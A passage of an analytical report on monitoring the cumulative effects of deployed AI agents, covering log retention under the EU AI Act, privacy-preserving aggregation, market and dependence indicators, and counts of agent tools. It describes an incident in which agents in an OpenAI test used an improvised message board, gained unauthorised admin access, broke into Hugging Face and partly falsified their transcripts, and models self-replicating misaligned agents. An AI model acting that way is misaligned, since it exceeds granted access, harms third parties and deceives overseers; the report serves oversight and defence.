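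The record leaves out the user's prompt, the conversation and the model's reasoning. It is therefore much less intrusive than a full transcript, but nobody could tell from it why an agent reserved the processors or whether its user wanted them. It is also small. If 200,000 instances each produced 100 records a day, at 200 bytes per record, a year's records would fit on one ordinary disk, taking up about 1.5 terabytes. It would make sense to keep records like this for years, and full transcripts for a much shorter time.

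### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Investigators have had to work out what a fleet of agents did together from records that nobody designed for the purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The instances were supposed to work separately, but many communicated through an improvised message board, and some broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 instances used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

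The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one instance's actions and reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries, which contained more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. By tracing messages to the instances that wrote and read them, the investigators could establish which instances had assigned work to which others.

With two records of the same events, they could also estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the instances behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many transcripts had gaps, so they could see a bit over 90% of the activity. A monitor of ordinary commerce could run the same check by sampling agents' orders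 from shops' records and looking for them in deployers' logs.

The investigators lost time because the transcripts showed when each instance started and stopped but not when it took each action. They had to estimate those times and check their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. The choice of transcripts also mattered. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received nearly 1,200 selected by whether the instance had used the board. Until then, they had mistaken an agent's name that recurred in the transcripts for a phase of a project.

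Some of the agents had also tampered with their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that did not show what the agent had really done. All the cases that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. This is a good reason for a tool provider or computing provider to keep a second record that the agent can't access.

Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The instances made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR expects that other errors remain.

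OpenAI missed the significance of several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A technical report by OpenAI describes what followed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test and to the board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it and took the service offline. The leaders handling the incident did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July.

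The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion on 16 July to an autonomous system of AI agents. On 19 July, another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate its own agents, but neither company had yet connected the two cases. Each company's records covered only part of the incident, and the connection emerged on 20 July when they compared them. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. The same outside account also appeared in both investigations.

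The incident is only a partial guide to slow effects. The connection was discovered twelve days after the new board appeared, while the records still existed, and the victim had its own logs and a strong reason to investigate. Real-time monitoring might have been enough in this case. OpenAI says its present system, which checks models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. When agents belonging to thousands of owners gradually accumulate a resource, there may be no victim to share evidence with, and the early records may be gone by the time anyone looks.

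### Six months of logs for harms that take years

The EU's AI Act will require logs only for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. The article specifies what logs must contain only for systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other bodily traits. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

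How long companies must keep the logs depends on other articles. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes Article 19. Under it, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains. (The Act uses "provider" for the company that puts a system on the market and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it, such as an employer with a hiring agent. The company that runs the agent and serves it to that employer would often be the provider.)

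None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists automatic logging among the postponed duties. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that are to check compliance.

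The six-month minimum is short for these harms. Suppose the biased hiring agents from the first section enter use in January 2028, and nobody compares the employers until 2031. Employers that kept logs only for the minimum period would have lost roughly the first three years of them. The technical documentation would still exist, because Article 18, in Osborne Clarke's copy, requires providers to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. It could show how the developers built and tested the agent, but not which applicants the agent rejected.

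A regulator could argue that the appropriate period for hiring is several years, and the wording seems to allow this. Data protection law supports a shorter period, and Article 19 is expressly subject to it.

Good record design can make up for some of this. If the company in the example continued for five years, it would hold 0.1825% of the region's capacity. Adding up the changes in the last six months of its log would reveal only about a tenth of that, but the latest record would show all of it if each record included the total held. Deployers could also save monthly totals before deleting the details, though the totals would be useful only for questions someone had anticipated.

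Longer retention for high-risk systems would still leave out most of the agents that contribute to slow accumulation. An agent that buys shoes or reserves processors probably isn't high-risk under the Act, however many copies of it are running. Article 12 also doesn't require logs to record the principal or the amount of any resource, because it is meant to make one system's functioning traceable.

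### Combining records without exposing users

Logs raise the same privacy problem as identifiers that follow a person's agents from site to site, and they also store what the agents did. Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much of their activity passes through a few deployers, and that governments or deployers could abuse this. Replacing names with pseudonyms gives little protection. Anyone who knew that Maria bought running shoes for €118 on a certain morning could find that purchase in the logs, learn her pseudonym and read everything else recorded under it.

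They propose giving each party only the access its legitimate purpose requires. Researchers might receive only summary statistics, while an investigator who wanted a named user's log would have to show a compelling need and perhaps get a third party's approval. They also mention data trusts, in which users' representatives decide who may use the data. These rules help as long as whoever holds the raw records obeys them. A more robust approach is to avoid collecting the raw records in one place, and several techniques make this possible to different degrees.

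Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, summarises conversations within a single deployer. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system drops groups with too few users. An analyst might learn what share of conversations concern job applications without reading any of them. This can reveal uses that nobody anticipated when choosing which fields to log. But the privacy protection depends on the model omitting identifying details, which isn't mathematically guaranteed. A description of what people talk about also doesn't show how much their agents hold.

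Secure aggregation lets several deployers compute a joint total without revealing their own figures. Suppose deployers A, B and C hold 120, 300 and 80 processors for their customers. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

- A and B agree on 5,417, A and C on 2,206, and B and C on 9,031.
- A reports 120 + 5,417 + 2,206 = 7,743.
- B reports 300 − 5,417 + 9,031 = 3,914.
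- C reports 80 − 2,206 − 9,031 = −11,157.

The three reports add up to 500, the true total, because every secret number is added once and subtracted once. Practical versions draw the secret numbers so that a single report reveals nothing, and they can recover if a deployer drops out halfway. They don't stop a deployer from entering a false figure. A and B could also work together to learn C's figure by subtracting their own from the total.

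Differential privacy deals with what a published total gives away. The idea is to add random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one principal's records were missing. Let $M$ be the procedure that turns records into a published number. It is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two sets of records $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one principal's records, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

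$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, adding or removing Maria's records can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely. A common way to achieve this for a total is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is $b = \Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one principal can change the total.

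Suppose a statistical office wants to publish how many processor-hours agents used in a month, and counts at most 100 hours per principal. Then $\Delta = 100$ and $b = 200$. Laplace noise stays within $b \ln 20$, or about three times $b$, 95% of the time, so the published figure will usually be within 600 hours of the truth. If principals use ten hours each on average, the same noise has very different effects on groups of different sizes:

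| Group | Principals | True total (hours) | Usual error | Error as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 200,000 | 2,000,000 | up to 600 | 0.03% |
| One sector | 2,000 | 20,000 | up to 600 | 3% |
| A small trade | 20 | 200 | up to 600 | 300% |

The noise hardly matters for the region, but it could easily make the published figure for the small trade negative. The method is meant to have this effect, because a reliable figure for 20 principals would reveal a good deal about each of them. As a result, the published statistics could fail to show a harm confined to a small group.

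Privacy is harder to protect when the office tracks slow trends, because each new figure reveals a little more about the same people. Under the simplest rule, the values of $\varepsilon$ for each figure add up. To keep the total at 0.5 over five years of monthly figures, the office would have to make the noise 60 times as large. The usual error would then reach 36,000 hours, which is 1.8% of the region's total but almost twice the sector's. More refined methods need less noise, though a long series still needs more than a single figure. The office also has to apply the guarantee to each principal, not just each agent instance. Otherwise, a person whose agent starts afresh every day would have 365 separate contributions in a year and very little protection.

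The most serious difficulty is that differential privacy hides the influence of any single contributor, which is what a monitor worried about concentration needs to see. Suppose one company's agents use 400,000 of the region's two million hours. With a cap of 100 hours per principal, the office would count only 100 of the company's hours, as it would for any other heavy user, and the published total would be about 1.6 million. If the office raised the cap to 400,000 to include the company in full, the noise would usually range up to 2.4 million hours, more than the region's total.

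Very large users therefore need different treatment. Chan and colleagues cite a precedent from financial regulation, where the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. A similar rule for agents could leave Maria in the noisy totals and require the company with 400,000 hours to report under its own name. If the company's agents were spread over several deployers, again only an intermediary that can match pseudonyms could find out that the company had passed the reporting threshold.

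## Which indicators would show growing resources, market influence or dependence?

A monitor can detect a company whose agents use 400,000 processor-hours by adding up that company's hours. Many cumulative effects don't come from a single company like this, so a monitor also needs ecosystem-level indicators, which describe the market as a whole. Each indicator needs a unit, a boundary and a date. "Agents' use of computing" is too vague to track, but two statistical offices could each calculate "the share of the region's rentable processors that agents held at the end of March" and get nearly the same answer.

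Agent-side indicators add up the recorded actions, such as orders, of agents that identify themselves. Outcome-side indicators track market conditions, such as prices or waiting times, regardless of who or what changed them.

| Harm | Agent-side indicator | Outcome-side indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Growing resources | Share of processors that agents hold | Free capacity, and the price of renting a processor |
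| Market influence | Agents' share of orders | Price swings, and how often sellers' prices move together |
| Dependence | Share of tasks that only agents now do | Quality of service while agents are out of action |

Agent-side figures leave out every agent without an identifier. They can also miss interactions, such as the one that creates a new peak in the car-charging example. Outcome-side figures include the effects of both, but they also include changes that agents didn't cause. For example, the price of renting a processor might rise because of a chip shortage.

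Agents' recorded share of processors is more informative when read alongside computing prices. If prices rise as the share climbs from 5% to 20%, agents are a plausible cause. If prices rise while the share stays at 5%, the cause is either something else or agents that nobody has marked. If the share climbs while prices stay flat, new capacity is probably keeping up with demand for now.

### Computing, money, accounts and permissions

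Anyone monitoring computing needs to know how much capacity agents hold as well as their share of it. If their share rises from 2% to 3% in a year when the region's capacity grows by 40%, their holdings have more than doubled (1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1), although the share is up by only one percentage point. Growth rates also give a rough idea of when the share might reach a given level. If it grows by half every year, it will go from 3% to 20% in a little under five years. The data would come from data centre operators, who know their total capacity but can separate out agents' reservations only if these carry an identifier.

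Money is harder to define. Maria's shopping agent has no money of its own, but it can spend up to €120 of hers. A monitor could add up the balances in accounts that agents control, agents' spending limits, or what they spent last month. Spending limits are the best guide to how much money agents could move at once, but they are the hardest to collect because thousands of deployers and banks each know only some of them.

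Accounts are easy to count but also easy to create in bulk, as Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents showed, so a monitor should count their owners too. It has to sort permissions by what they allow, because a simple total would give permission to read a calendar the same weight as permission to move a company's funds.

One indicator comes from the tools that developers publish for agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts these into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. It also separates tools for a single service from general ones, such as those that control a web browser, and uses a US survey of occupations to rate how consequential decisions are in the work each tool supports. The share of action tools among all downloads gives a rough indication of what agents can do.

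The data are public, so a government can begin without asking companies for them. But a download shows only that someone installed a tool, and an agent may never have used it. Stein also expects the method to become less informative about particular sectors as agents switch to general tools, and to stop being useful if agents build their own tools as needed.

### Counting agents that can add more agents

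The number of agents is itself an indicator, and its growth could change direction once the number is large enough. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue goals nobody wanted them to have. These agents break into computers and use them to run more agents. In each interval of length $\tau$, the population loses a fraction $\mu$ of its members, for example because someone shuts them down. A successful break-in adds $\kappa$ agents, on average, for every agent that took part. If each of $N$ agents works alone and succeeds with probability $q$, then

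$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu).$$

The population grows if $q$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$ and shrinks if $q$ is smaller. The population's current size doesn't affect this threshold, because doubling the number of agents doubles both additions and losses.

This changes if the agents share what they discover and attempt each break-in together. Their joint probability of success, $p(N)$, then rises with their number. Crawley and Tanaka derive a formula for it by treating a break-in as a search through many possible sequences of steps, which a larger group can explore further:

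$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate in a test with $N_{\text{ref}}$ agents, and $\beta$ measures how much collaboration helps. Replacing $q$ with $p(N)$ in the growth equation gives a critical size,

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - \mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Smaller populations of agents decline and larger ones grow, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in groups than alone.

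In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to make up for losses. If $\beta$, the benefit of collaboration, is 0.035, the critical size is about 463. The population would shrink in the laboratory's tests, but deploying 500 agents of the same kind could still set off self-sustaining growth. The critical size would be about 811 if $\beta$ were 0.03 and about 304 if it were 0.04, so a small error in measuring $\beta$ greatly changes how many agents seem safe to deploy.

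Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems that can help add more. A copied model that isn't running doesn't count, and a controller and its internal subagents count as one if they act as one system. Totals of registered accounts or running instances could therefore be far too high. A monitor would also have to know which agents work together, because 500 agents that share a message board could be above the threshold when 500 isolated ones are not.

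Some of the model's assumptions probably make growth look easier than it would be. It holds the loss rate constant, although a larger population should be easier to notice and shut down, and it assumes that the agents don't run out of computers to take over. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy theory, and it does not establish whether any current population is near a threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published cybersecurity results cover groups of at most 16.

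*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also draws on ecology, deriving three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. To calculate indicators of this kind, a monitor would need to repeatedly measure a population and what adds to it or reduces it.

Wildlife research suggests watching those additions and losses directly. According to *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems*, repeated counts may not reveal a problem until long after it began, while changes in deaths or births can give an earlier warning. For agents, the equivalents are shutdowns and new starts. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 agents normally gains and loses 2,000 a month. If shutdowns fall to 1,500, a 25% drop, the fleet grows by only 5% in the first month, which could pass for ordinary variation. Before counting starts and shutdowns, the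 monitor would have to link successive instances of the same agent. Otherwise, a company that replaces an agent with a fresh instance every morning would add 365 starts and 365 shutdowns a year without any change in its fleet.

### Finding groups that work as one

A count of agents doesn't show how they are organised. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that human-level general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents that delegate work to one another. Such a system would have no launch date, so the paper proposes watching for structural signs of it, such as a stable group of agents that exchange a great deal with each other and form what it calls an intelligence core.

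To find such a group, a monitor can use an interaction graph, in which each point is an agent and each line shows how much two agents exchange. The monitor could draw the graph every week, use software to find groups that communicate more among themselves than with outsiders, and check how long their membership lasts. If a group of 40 agents sends 30% of its messages to its own members in January and 85% in June, and 36 of the original agents remain, the group has become much more self-contained.

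This pattern isn't alarming in itself, because a hospital's scheduling agents might also produce it. Tomašev and colleagues would look for it alongside growing resources, closer coordination and sudden jumps in the problems the group can solve. They also suggest tracking how fast existing agents create new ones and whether one group is monopolising computing capacity. They want to keep the exact trigger levels hidden, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit.

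This indicator requires more data than any of those above. The monitor must know who contacted whom, when and how much, and must recognise the same agent from week to week. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult when agents may be copied, deleted and restarted, or may act through proxies. If every instance lasted a day, no group in the graph would last longer than a day unless the monitor linked each instance to its successor.

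Their proposal places the agents in a controlled market, where every agent has a registered owner and a tamper-proof ledger records what it does. The market's operator could draw the whole interaction graph, whereas each company on the open web has only the part that involves its own service. Interaction graphs are therefore most practical within one deployer or platform. METR's investigators reconstructed part of one by tracing which of OpenAI's instances had assigned work to others.

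### Share, concentration and correlation in markets

Stein suggests four measures that a monitoring framework could track in finance. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column lists the data each measure would need.

| Measure | Example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of all transactions | Agents make 12% of card payments | Payment messages that mark agents |
| Concentration in particular market segments or time windows | Agents make 70% of the transfers between 2 and 3 a.m. | The same, with the time and type of each transaction |
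| Correlation patterns | Agents at different banks withdraw deposits on the same days | A long series of each agent's transactions |
| Early signs of stress that agents cause | Payments fail more often when agents are busy | Records of failures, and a baseline without the agents |

Only the fourth measure describes harm, and it is the hardest to obtain because someone must show that agents caused the stress. The others describe conditions in which harm would be more likely or more severe. Stein notes that regulators also need models of how trouble would develop in each sector. Without such models, nobody can say how concentrated agents' transfers would have to be to become dangerous.

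Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the share of firm $i$ in per cent. A monopoly scores $100^2 = 10{,}000$. A market of a thousand firms with equal shares scores only 10, because each firm has 0.1%, the square of 0.1 is 0.01, and there are a thousand of them. The merger guidelines that US competition authorities published in 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so a market with a score of 10 looks extremely competitive.

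Now suppose all thousand firms leave their decisions to agents, and the agents run on three models, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The index by model is

$$50^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 = 3{,}800.$$

The firms haven't changed, so a score of 10 is still the right measure of whether one firm can dictate prices. The score of 3,800 is better for judging the risk of shared mistakes. If we pick two transactions at random, there is a 38% chance that agents on the same model made both, but only a 0.1% chance that the same firm did.

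We can also calculate what this does to errors. Suppose each model has a 1% chance, independently of the others, of a bad day on which all its agents err. The average share of the market that errs is 1% however many models there are, but the standard deviation, the typical size of the swings around that average, is

$$\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99 \times \frac{\text{HHI}}{10{,}000}}.$$

This comes to about 0.3 percentage points for a thousand independent firms and 6.1 points for three models. With three models, most days would have no errors, but on the rest at least a fifth of the market would err together.

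The score depends on what the monitor treats as shared. If the models with 50% and 20% run in one company's data centres and the third model runs elsewhere, the index by data centre company is $70^2 + 30^2 = 5{,}800$. Two versions of one model might or might not share a flaw. To calculate any of these figures, the monitor has to know which model each agent runs on, and usually only the deployer's records show that. The index also doesn't measure how much of the market agents handle. A flaw in the largest of the three models would affect 0.5% of all transactions if agents made 1% of them, and 30% if agents made 60%. The index is therefore little use without the first of Stein's measures.

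Correlation between agents can matter even when it is too small to notice in any one pair. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell one share, with even odds. If they choose independently, most purchases and sales cancel out, typically leaving a difference of about 32 shares. If the choices of any two agents have correlation $\rho$, the variance of that difference is $1{,}000 \times (1 + 999\rho)$, so $\rho = 0.01$ raises the typical difference to about 105 shares. Someone comparing the agents two at a time could easily overlook so small a correlation, although it more than triples the pressure on the price. A monitor should therefore track the fleet's combined orders as well.

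Agents may also act alike because they all read the same news, as human traders do. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that there is no direct measure of interactions between AI models. The board, which coordinates national financial authorities, suggests that authorities could instead count how many institutions use each widely used model or source of training data, find out how far AI systems act without people in important markets, and test whether prices swing more where adoption is higher. The board warns that causes are difficult to establish this way, partly because firms reveal little about how they use AI.

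### Seven drivers of stress in a fleet

Separate indicators leave open how much danger they add up to. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose a way to combine them, modelled on the stress tests that supervisors use for banks. Their forecast rests on seven drivers, which are listed here with likely sources of data:

| Driver | What it measures | Likely source |
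|---|---|---|
| Adversary pressure | How common attacks are | Security incident reports |
| Fleet concentration | A Herfindahl index over shared models, prompts and tools | Deployers' records |
| Autonomy | Average number of steps between human checks | Activity logs |
| Breadth of permissions | Total harm that agents could do with the permissions they have | Permission settings |
| Model drift | Time since someone last validated the model | Test records |
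| Containment coverage | Total harm that safeguards could prevent or reverse in time | Audits of safeguards |
| Interaction intensity | How freely agents can send each other prompts | Network settings or audits |

A statistical model would estimate from past incidents how much weight to give each driver, then forecast expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases. An ordinary average can understate the danger of a shared failure. Suppose each agent causes an average of one unit of harm per day through separate accidents, and each day there is a 1% chance of a shared failure that adds 100 units per agent. The ordinary average is 2 units per agent. The average over the worst 5% of days is $100 \times 0.01/0.05 + 1 = 21$, and adding more agents of the same kind does not reduce it. Without the shared failure, this worst-case average would approach 1 as the fleet grew,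 because the separate accidents would even out.

Nagaraj and Lee would check the forecast against a second estimate, built agent by agent. For harm that someone can still reverse, they subtract the damage safeguards can contain from the damage agents can do, after adjusting both for the level of stress. Suppose a fleet could do €100 million of damage and its safeguards could contain €50 million. On a calm day, the estimate might count 10% of the potential damage and 90% of the safeguards' capacity, leaving €35 million of spare protection (10 − 45 = −35). If stress changes these figures to 60% and 30%, the damage exceeds the protection by €45 million (60 − 15 = 45). Nagaraj and Lee prove, for their model, that the two estimates agree only if the drivers capture everything that matters. A persistent difference would therefore suggest that the monitor is failing to measure something important.

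They also prove that if agents copy each other more when conditions get worse, the fleet faces a shared risk even if every agent runs on a different model. Agents in a fleet with a very low concentration index could therefore still all rush into the same action, so a monitor should measure correlation separately in turbulent and calm periods.

The main obstacle is setting the weights. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers throughout and describe calibration with real data as the central unsolved problem. A handful of serious incidents is too few to estimate seven weights with any confidence, and waiting for more would be an unattractive way to improve the estimate. For now, the drivers are more useful as a list of things to record than as a basis for forecasting.

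### What would be lost without the agents

The Financial Stability Board suggests tracking the share of institutions that use AI, by size and type of use, and keeping inventories that separate critical operations from minor internal ones. Where authorities can't collect this information directly, they could look at patents, job advertisements or spending on technology. These indicators measure adoption, but two organisations with the same level of adoption can depend on their agents to very different degrees.

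Suppose agents do work worth €1 million a day at each of two ports. At the first, staff could take over 80% of the work at once, and the port could restore the rest in five days. At the second, staff could take over only 20%, and it would take 60 days to hire and train people for the remainder. If $v$ is the daily value of the work, $f$ the share with a working human fallback and $T$ the number of days needed to replace the rest, the loss from a sudden withdrawal is roughly

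$$L = v(1 - f)T.$$

The first port would lose €1 million and the second €48 million, although a survey of adoption would show no difference between them.

To estimate $f$, a monitor needs a list of the tasks that agents perform and evidence that people can still do them. A written emergency plan is weak evidence, because the staff it names may have left or may not have done the work for years. A monitor should count a fallback as working only if people have recently done the task at roughly the normal volume. $T$ depends on how long it takes to hire people, train them and restore access to older systems. It can grow while adoption stays flat, for example if a port closes its training programme.

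The board's indicators of dependence mostly concern suppliers. Authorities could measure the share of institutions' AI applications that comes from outside companies, keep registers of critical AI services, and count how many of those services rely on one provider or on several closely connected ones. They could also count the systemically important institutions whose critical operations use outside AI services. Most of this information would have to come from the institutions, which don't all use the same definitions. Some class a bought model they have modified as third-party and others class it as their own, so two banks could report the same system differently.

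The board also suggests comparing the cost and performance of widely used AI services, often from public rankings, to judge how easily one could replace another. This comparison helps if a single provider fails, but it gives little indication of what would happen if people had to do the work, or if all of a large provider's customers tried to move to a smaller one at once.

Outages are more direct evidence because they show what happens when agents stop. The board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variance of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors were using ChatGPT for its absence to affect the market, though a change in trading is not necessarily a loss.

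Losses in short outages are a poor guide to losses in longer ones. Customers may wait two hours for an agent to return, so the measured loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 360 would seriously underestimate the cost of a month-long outage. Short outages can also lead to overestimates, since a sudden outage at the busiest time of year may cost more per hour than a withdrawal that everyone has prepared for. To get better figures, an operator could switch its agents off for a day, one department at a time, and record how much work the staff complete, how many mistakes they make and how long the backlog takes to clear.

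## What do current measurements of deployed agents show?

Most published measurements of deployed agents use existing data, such as public download counts, product documentation and the records of companies that sell AI models. They don't measure dependence directly, as switching agents off for a day would.

### Counting 177,436 tools

Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, counted the tools that developers publish for agents. The count covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Developers bundle these tools into small programs called MCP servers. One server might let an agent read and edit a calendar, and another might let it control a web browser.

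Stein found 73,338 candidate MCP servers on GitHub and Smithery, a registry of such servers. He removed duplicates, entries that nobody had starred and pages that weren't servers, which left 19,388 servers. These offered 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools into perception, reasoning and action, and matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download figures from two large package registries.

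Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, mainly because of general tools for controlling a browser or computer. Monthly downloads of all tools grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Servers mainly for software and IT work accounted for 90% of downloads.

The number of servers able to make payments grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of tools of all kinds grew 36-fold in the same period, so payment servers don't seem to have grown faster than the rest, although comparing servers with tools is rough. More strikingly, Stein found a trend towards tools that let agents transfer cryptocurrency directly. Such transfers are harder to reverse and less regulated than card payments.

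The starting figure of 47 may be too high. Stein dated each tool by the day its server first appeared but read the servers' descriptions later, in October 2025 or February 2026. A server that opened in January 2025 and gained a payment tool in August would count as a payment server from January.

### What download figures leave out

Download counts depend partly on how people set up their computers. A company that starts a fresh virtual machine every morning may download the same server 365 times a year, while a company that keeps one machine running downloads it once. Servers that run remotely may need no download. Stein also had to treat each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has 15 action tools and five perception tools, an agent that installs it and only reads pages still adds three times as much to the action count as to the perception count.

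On one of the two registries, the 13 most popular servers had 79% of all downloads. The rise in action tools could therefore reflect the popularity of a few browser tools more than a change in what most agents do.

The automatic labels were only partly reliable. People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning also labelled samples. They agreed with the model on 81% of tools when sorting them into perception, reasoning and action, on 83% of servers when judging payment functions, and on 72% of servers when judging whether they were general-purpose. Some agreement happens by chance, so Stein also reports Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.7 for the three kinds of tool, but 0.4 for payment functions and 0.3 for general purpose.

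Random labelling errors at a constant rate would not explain the rise in action tools, because they would make it look smaller than it was. If the model had mislabelled 19% of action tools and 19% of other tools throughout the period, the measured shares of 27% and 65% would correspond to true shares of about 13% and 74%. Errors would distort the result more if they affected one of the 13 servers with most of the downloads, or if they became more common over time.

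The count leaves out tools that companies build for internal use, so it is a lower bound on what agents can do. It also doesn't record how people use general-purpose tools, whose share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%. An agent could use the same browser tool to buy shoes, reserve processors or read the news.

The study is relevant to cumulative effects such as agents' growing resources and market influence, because an agent needs action tools to acquire or trade anything. It measures what agents are equipped to do, but not how much money they moved or how many processors they kept.

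### The trial with the Bank of England

The monitor was part of a continuing collaboration between the institute and the Bank of England, which oversees UK financial stability. In the trial, payment tools served as an early sign of where agents might start to handle money. Stein suggests that authorities could use such signs to decide which companies to interview and whose usage data to request, but gives no example of the Bank acting on them.

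Some evidence suggests that public tools are an early sign of commercial products. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chat products in April and August 2025. An unofficial server for a cryptocurrency wallet from the exchange Coinbase appeared in January 2025, three months before the official version. Surveys of regulated companies tend to detect such products months or a year later, though they can reveal internal tools that never appear in public. Both examples are successes chosen in hindsight, so the Bank would also need to know how many early tools were never followed by commercial products before deciding how much weight to give a new one.

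The Bank of England's assessment of agents in finance is much less alarming than a 34-fold increase would suggest. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in April that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that would threaten the system. She added that the risks would probably increase, perhaps rapidly, and that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. In a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), she said that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still made the payments.

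So well over a thousand servers could make payments while people still carried out most of the transactions that agents recommended. An early indicator should rise before what it warns of, but the Bank couldn't have estimated agents' share of payments from the number of servers. If that number had risen tenfold, the Bank still couldn't have told from it whether agents' share had reached 0.1% or 10%.

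### What the developers of 30 agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Its researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents' behaviour. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Safety had the most gaps, with 135 of 240 entries empty.

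Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 had no available information about outside testing. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than its underlying model. Developers published capability benchmark results somewhat more often, for nine agents.

An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, so the developer may still have run the tests. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

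How agents identify themselves affects how much an outside monitor can see. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or other people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only seven agents had a stable software name and published network addresses that a website could check. A website that relied on these to count agents could miss the other 23, including six that present themselves much like human visitors. The developers of 16 agents made no clear statement about how their agents behave on websites, such as whether the agents respect a site's request that automated visitors stay away.

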